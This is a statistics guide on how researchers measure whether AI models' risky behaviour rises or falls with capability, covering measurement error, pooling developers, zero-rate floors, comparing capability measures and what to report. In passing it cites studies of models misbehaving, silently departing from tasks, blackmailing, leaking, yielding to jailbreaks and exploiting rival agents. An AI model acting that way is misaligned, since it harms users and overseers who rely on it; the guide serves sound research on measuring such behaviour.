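Many capability scores, including those from PCA, are standardised to have a standard deviation of 1. Jerzak and Jessee point out that this standardisation makes the slope shrink less. With a reliability of 0.8, the slope per standard deviation shrinks to 89% of its true size (the square root of 0.8), or to 67% after the adjustment for date.

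Jerzak and Jessee also warn against a popular remedy, in which researchers draw many plausible versions of each score, run the regression on each version and average the slopes. Each draw adds noise, so the average slope is even flatter. Refitting a capability index on random selections of benchmarks and averaging the slopes could flatten the trend in the same way. Jerzak and Jessee recommend estimating the scores and the regression together where possible. Otherwise, a researcher can build two scores from separate sets of benchmarks, use the correlation between them to estimate the reliability, and correct the slope. The correction also widens the confidence interval, so it doesn't make a weak result significant.

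### What "controlling for capability" leaves behind

Measurement error does more harm when capability is a control variable in a comparison of developers. Suppose two developers' models behave identically at equal capability, the log-odds of misbehaving rise by 0.5 per unit of capability, and developer A's models are on average 2 units more capable than developer B's. The whole gap of 1.0 in log-odds is then due to capability. If error shrinks the estimated slope to 60% of its true value, the regression attributes only 0.6 of the gap to capability and the other 0.4 to the developer. Developer A's models then appear to have about 1.5 times the odds of misbehaving that developer B's have, even after controlling for capability.

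Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how often controlling for an unreliable measure produces false findings. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat drives both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to about zero, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, sales appeared to predict deaths independently of heat in 92% of runs.

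More data makes this worse, because a larger sample detects the leftover difference more reliably. For a reliability of 0.8, Westfall and Yarkoni put the rate of false findings at 7% with 30 observations and strong correlations, and at 25% with 30,000 observations and weak ones. At a reliability of 0.4, the two rates are 12% and 76%. A study of 30 models is therefore fairly safe from false findings of this kind if each model counts as one observation. Counting each episode as an observation instead treats a sample of 30 as one of thousands, which can make a small leftover difference appear highly significant.

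### Pooling developers

Combining several developers' models can reverse a trend that holds within each developer's models, a case of Simpson's paradox. The two developers below are invented.

| | Capability scores | Risky behaviour rates |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 40, 50, 60 | 30%, 25%, 20% |
| Developer B | 60, 70, 80 | 50%, 45%, 40% |

Within each developer's models, the misbehaviour rate falls by 0.5 percentage points per point of capability. A single line fitted to all six models rises by 0.4 percentage points per point of capability. Adding a developer term to the regression gives a slope of −0.5 again and shows that developer B's models misbehave 30 percentage points more often at equal capability.

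Both slopes are correct descriptions. The rising line suits a forecast for the whole market, as long as the strongest models keep coming from developer B. The slope within developers is a better guide to the effect of capability, because it removes any difference between developers that stays the same across their models. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* runs its regressions both with and without developer terms when testing whether agents exploit less capable rivals. This is good practice, because readers should know if the two slopes disagree.

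The equation above still gives every developer the same slope. When developers' slopes have opposite signs, as in the agent-safety audit, the common slope averages them towards zero and may describe none of them. *DEPART* (2026), which studies why language models do worse in some languages, had the same problem with a measure of how finely a model splits up words. The measure's effect was close to zero overall but differed between models, so the study gave each model its own slope.

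Four models from one developer are too few to estimate a precise slope, but it is still easy to count how many developers show a trend in the same direction. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which measures how far models silently depart from the task they were given, compares smaller and larger models in five families. On safety topics, its gap score rose from 12.7 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 44.3 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The gap widened faster on safety topics than on capability topics in four of the five families, but a result of four or more would happen by chance 19% of the time. Comparisons within a family are still more convincing than a single line fitted to all the models, because they hold much of the training recipe fixed.

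### Narrow ranges and selected samples

Capability varies little in a study of only leading models. If capability and misbehaviour have a correlation of 0.6 across all models, halving the spread of capability lowers it to about 0.35. The underlying slope stays the same, but its standard error doubles. The reliability of the capability measure also falls, from 0.8 to 0.5, because the true differences between models shrink and the measurement errors don't. The measured slope is then half its true size. A flat trend among the top ten models is therefore weak evidence that capability doesn't matter.

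Selection can also create a trend. Suppose that developers train equal numbers of strong and weak models, half of each kind misbehave, and nobody releases the weak models that misbehave. Among released models, half of the strong ones misbehave and none of the weak ones do. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a test of whether language models can spot statistical traps, includes this trap as Berkson's paradox. No adjustment in the regression fixes it, because the missing models aren't in the data.

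### Floors

Many models never misbehave in a given environment. In the *Propensity Inference* data, this is true of 74 of the 253 pairings of model and environment. All 678 of GPT-5's unsanctioned episodes come from one of the 11 environments.

A rate of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so a researcher can't calculate each model's log-odds and fit a line to them. The episode-level regression can handle a few models with a rate of zero, because zero out of 300 episodes still shows that the rate is probably below 1%. It fails if every model from one developer is at zero, because the best-fitting developer term is then infinitely negative. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) had this problem with a different outcome, success at a team task. Ten of its 13 models never succeeded, so the data couldn't show whether the experimental condition changed their odds of success. Prior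 distributions that rule out extreme values keep the estimates finite. Järviniemi and colleagues used one for each intercept, centred on a rate of about 5%. But for a model at zero, the exact estimate then depends more on the prior than on the data.

Dropping the models with a rate of zero is worse. If the most capable models are the ones that never misbehave, leaving them out hides the fall in the rate as capability rises.

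It is better to use scenarios in which the models misbehave at different rates. When Wang and colleagues tested jailbreaks with a single template, 11 of the 22 models refused every request. When they averaged over three templates, no model had a perfect score. Researchers can also rewrite a scenario until it provokes some misbehaviour, but if they do this with one strong model, that model will tend to have a high rate, which biases the fitted slope upwards. To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tuned their scenarios on randomly chosen models and random combinations of factors.

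### Curves

The logistic equation assumes that log-odds rise or fall at a constant rate, but in real data the rate can change. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct MMLU-Pro answer by 1.10 among the major developers' smaller models and by 0.47 among their larger ones. From a starting score of 50%, these increases would bring the score to 75% and 62% respectively. A line fitted to the smaller models would therefore have greatly overestimated the improvement among the larger ones.

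A behaviour rate can even rise and then fall, because skill and willingness may move in opposite directions.

| Capability | Able to do it | Does it when able | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 60% | 45% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 15% | 15% |

A straight line through these four invented rates rises by less than two percentage points per step. It misses the steep climb at the start and the drop at the end, and it predicts a higher rate for the next model even though the rate is already falling.

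Adding a squared term, $\gamma c_m^2$, lets the curve bend once, which is about as much as data from 20 or 30 models can support. One unusual model at the top of the range can produce that bend by itself, so the researcher should refit the curve without the strongest model and check whether the bend remains.

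## Comparing measures on the same models and reporting the result

Researchers who have two capability scores for every model can fit the regression once with each. The two slopes are in different units, so they usually compare correlations to see which measure predicts the behaviour rate better. Often they can't tell, because good measures of capability mostly agree with one another and few studies include enough models to distinguish them.

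### Keeping the models the same

Both correlations have to be computed on the same models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how fast progress at the frontier erodes demand for existing models. With the paper's own capability index, the estimated rate is 2.78 a year for the full sample but 2.27 for the 93 model versions that also had ECI scores. Using the ECI on those 93 versions gives 2.34. Changing the sample therefore moved the estimate by 18%, while changing the measure moved it by 3%. Someone who compared only 2.78 with 2.34 would wrongly attribute the difference to the measure.

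In that study the two indices correlate at 0.95 across 118 versions. Even such close agreement leaves some room for different trends. If the behaviour rate correlates at $r_1$ with one measure, and the two measures correlate at $r_{12}$, its correlation with the second measure can lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{12}\,r_1 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_1^2)}$$

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) combines 37 kinds of behaviour into one alignment factor, on which a higher score means better behaviour. Across 19 models, this factor correlates at 0.72 with the ECI. Another capability measure that correlates at 0.9 with the ECI across those models could correlate with the factor anywhere from 0.35 to 0.95. Weak trends can even reverse, because two measures that correlate at 0.9 with each other can correlate at +0.22 and −0.22 with the same behaviour.

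### Williams's test

Suppose that in a study of 20 models, the behaviour rate correlates at 0.45 with one measure and at 0.35 with another, and the two measures correlate at 0.9 with each other. The first correlation just passes a 5% significance test and the second doesn't. Each test compares a correlation with zero rather than with the other correlation, so the two results don't show that the first measure predicts better. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, call it a fallacy to infer a difference from such results.

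A test that Williams published in 1959 does compare them. With $n$ models and $\bar r$ for the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$, it calculates

$$t=(r_1-r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-3)(1+r_{12})}{2D+\bar r^2\,\frac{n-3}{n-1}\,(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

$$D = 1-r_1^2-r_2^2-r_{12}^2+2\,r_1r_2r_{12}$$

In the example, $D$ is 1 − 0.2025 − 0.1225 − 0.81 + 0.2835, or 0.1485. The top of the fraction is 17 × 1.9, or 32.3, and the bottom is 0.297. The square root of their ratio is 10.4, so $t$ is 0.1 × 10.4, or about 1.0. With 17 degrees of freedom ($n-3$), $t$ would have to reach 2.11 to be significant at the 5% level. If the two measures predicted equally well, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 31% of the time.

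If the three correlations stayed the same, the gap would reach the 5% level with 66 models. A study of that size would still miss a true gap of 0.1 about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 125 models. With 20 models, the observed gap has to be about 0.19 to reach the 5% level.

The free R package from Diedenhofen and Musch runs the test in one line:

```
cocor.dep.groups.overlap(r.jk = 0.45, r.jh = 0.35, r.kh = 0.9, n = 20, test = "williams1959")
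```

Without the last argument, the package runs ten tests and the user has to choose between them. García‐Pérez (2024, *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*) simulated all ten with samples of 20 to 200. Five had false-positive rates too far from the intended 5%, and the paper recommends Williams's test over the others.

The correlation between the two measures matters as much as the number of models. If it were 0.6 in the example instead of 0.9, the study would need about 250 models, because less similar measures share less of their random error. García‐Pérez remarks that papers rarely report this correlation, and readers can't run the test without it. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, for example, scores on R-Judge correlate at 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA across 20 models. The difference between these correlations gives a $t$ of 1.65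 if MMLU and GPQA correlate at 0.7, 2.06 at 0.8 and 3.29 at 0.9, and only the last of these values is significant.

PropensityBench plots 12 models, *Pressure Reveals Character* has ECI scores for 19, the AISI study includes 23, and the largest comparison by Wang and colleagues includes 41. None reaches 66, so most published studies are too small to show which of two good capability measures predicts better, unless the difference is large.

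Even these numbers are optimistic, because Williams's test assumes that models are independent, even when they come from the same developer, and that the data are roughly normal. In García‐Pérez's simulations, strongly skewed data produced far too many false positives, and more data made the problem worse. Time horizons in minutes are strongly skewed, so a researcher should take their logarithm or replace every variable with ranks. Running the test on ranks compares Spearman correlations. *Comparison of Reachable Workspace Capacity to Real-World Arm Use Performance*, a study of stroke patients, did this and also computed a confidence interval for each difference between correlations by resampling the patients 10,000 times. A study of AI models can resample whole developers in the same way.

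### Predicting a developer left out of the regression

A measure can correlate well with behaviour because of a single developer's models. To check for this, a researcher leaves out one developer's models, fits the regression to the rest, predicts the rates of the behaviour in the models left out, and repeats this for every developer. The regression can't include developer terms, because there is no data to estimate the term for the developer left out.

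The three developers below are invented, with two models each.

| Developer | Behaviour rates | Scores on index | Scores on exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 20% | 20, 30 | 20, 30 |
| B | 20%, 10% | 40, 20 | 20, 30 |
| C | 40%, 50% | 40, 60 | 60, 70 |

The index predicts the rate for a left-out developer's models better than the exam does, although the rate's correlation across all six models is slightly higher with the exam (0.94) than with the index (0.92). A line fitted to the exam scores of A and B is flat and predicts 15% for both of C's models. A line fitted to the index scores of A and B predicts 22% and 33%, which is still too low but much closer. Over all three rounds, the typical error (root mean square) is 18 percentage points for the exam and 11 for the index. Predicting the average of the other developers' models every time gives an error of 22 points, so using the exam is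 only a little better than that.

With real rates, it is better to fit logistic curves and score the predictions with the log score. For an actual rate $y$ and a predicted rate $p$, the penalty is

$$-\,y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

The penalty, relative to a perfect prediction, is then about nine times as large for predicting 4% when the rate is 1% as for predicting 43% when the rate is 40%. The squared error would be the same in both cases.

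The number of developers limits this comparison. A rough test is to count how many developers each measure predicts better. With five developers, one measure will win for all five about 6% of the time even if the two are equally good, so that result is not significant at the 5% level. With seven developers, a measure has to win for all seven to reach significance (1.6%), because one measure will win for six or more 12.5% of the time by chance.

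When a study isn't making a forecast, the measure that predicts best may still be the wrong one, because a score that overlaps with the behaviour by construction will do well on both tests.

### What changed when studies swapped measures

The AISI study is the closest to a direct test on recent models. When Järviniemi and colleagues replaced time horizons with the ECI in an appendix, they again saw no strong trend in how much strategic factors explain misbehaviour. This is reassuring about that conclusion, but it doesn't show that a trend in the behaviour rate would remain with the ECI, because the appendix doesn't plot that rate. The appendix also gives no correlation, and it plots models individually instead of in four groups, so the measure wasn't the only change. The code and transcripts are public, so another researcher could regress the behaviour rate on both measures.

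Ren and colleagues report how scores on safety tests correlate with both training compute and their capability score. Higher safety scores again mean safer behaviour. The table includes three tests of bias. BBQ Ambiguous uses questions that can't be answered from the given information to test whether a model relies on stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs also tests for stereotypes, and Discrim-Eval measures whether decisions such as loan approvals differ between groups.

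| Safety benchmark | Capability score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | +82.2% | +81.6% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | +33.2% | +34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | +28.5% | +2.8% |

No correlation changes sign between the capability and compute columns. The strong ones barely change, but most of the weaker ones are much smaller in the compute column. On MACHIAVELLI, the capability column suggests a substantial decline in ethical behaviour, and the compute column suggests a modest one.

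Compute is a noisier measure of capability, but noise alone doesn't explain this pattern, because random error in the predictor would shrink every correlation by about the same factor, and the sycophancy correlation didn't shrink at all. The change of sample may be part of the reason, because Ren and colleagues had compute figures for only 21 of their 26 chat models. Dropping five models at random would typically move one of the weaker correlations by about 8 percentage points, and these five weren't chosen at random. The capability score may also reflect something that compute doesn't measure, such as how well chat training prepared a model for the test format. Recalculating the capability column for the same 21 models would help separate these explanations.

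*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, replaced the ECI with Artificial Analysis's index, and two of its main results kept the same direction. But Artificial Analysis's index covered only 55% of the 18,574 papers. This audit and the study of demand show that broad indices can be interchangeable for some outcomes, but neither tested this for risky behaviour.

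Most studies of risky behaviour report a single measure of capability. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, for example, finds a rank correlation of −0.07 between models' solo profits and their rate of misconduct (p = 0.83).

### A first measure and a second for each purpose

For each of the four purposes, the second measure should have different weaknesses from the first. Two knowledge exams make a poor pair, because the same leaked questions or practice with the test format can raise both scores.

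| Purpose | First choice | Second measure | Chief danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast a future model's rate | ECI | Logarithm of the time horizon | The trend may change beyond the models tested |
| Compare developers at equal capability | Average of several hard benchmarks, all run under one procedure | Score on harmless tasks like those in the behaviour test | A test that favours one developer's models looks like a difference in behaviour |
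| Audit a safety benchmark | Common factor from a battery without safety tests | ECI | The battery contains a close relative of the benchmark |
| Test whether capability causes the behaviour | Score on harmless versions of the same tasks | Common factor | Safety training changes along with capability |

The ECI is the first measure for forecasting because it covers many models and still leaves room for higher scores. It is the second measure for an audit because the auditor can't choose its benchmarks. In the causal study, the second measure shows whether a trend is specific to the relevant skill or also appears with general capability. Preference ratings are missing because they mainly suit questions about what people prefer, and training compute is missing because it measures an input rather than capability.

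If the two measures give similar trends, the result doesn't depend much on which one is used. If the trends differ, researchers should report both and look for the models that cause the difference. Averaging the measures would hide the difference.

### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the regression and try a different measure. That requires the following:

- The measure, its version and the date of the scores. *Frontier Lag* used a frozen copy of the ECI from April 2026 and published the underlying benchmark scores, so others can build a different index from the same data.
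- The reasoning setting in the capability tests and in the behaviour tests. The ECI takes a model's best result on each benchmark across settings, so it can overstate the capability of a model that the study ran at low effort.
- Every model left out, with the rule that excluded it, and every score that someone estimated instead of measuring. Wang and colleagues required valid answers on 90% of R-Judge's records. This rule removed GPT-5, which gave valid answers on only 20%.
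- The uncertainty from the choice of models and of developers. Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm was more closely related to resisting jailbreaks than to avoiding blackmail and leaks, by 0.59. The 95% interval for this gap ran from 0.07 to 1.10 when they resampled models, but started at 0.00 when they resampled developers.
- The slope and correlation under every measure the study tried, on the same models, together with the correlations between the measures.

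The last item guards against choosing a measure after seeing the slopes. Suppose capability has no relation to the behaviour. A researcher who tries two measures that correlate at 0.9 will find at least one "significant" trend about 7% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With seven measures that correlate at 0.675, the average for Ren and colleagues' benchmarks, the figure is about 18%. A researcher can choose a measure this way without intending to mislead anyone, because it is easy to find a good argument for whichever measure gave the clearest result.

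Naming the main measure in a public, dated plan before collecting the behaviour data prevents this. Järviniemi and colleagues registered their plan in advance and listed where they departed from it. Before the last stage of their expansion, Wang and colleagues predicted in writing that the correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks would fall between −0.20 and +0.25, and that its interval would exclude the earlier −0.44. The correlation was −0.16, as predicted, but the interval still included −0.44. They label all their analyses exploratory because their notes have no independent timestamp and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. A researcher who thinks of a better measure after seeing the data can also label that analysis exploratory, then test the measure on models released later.
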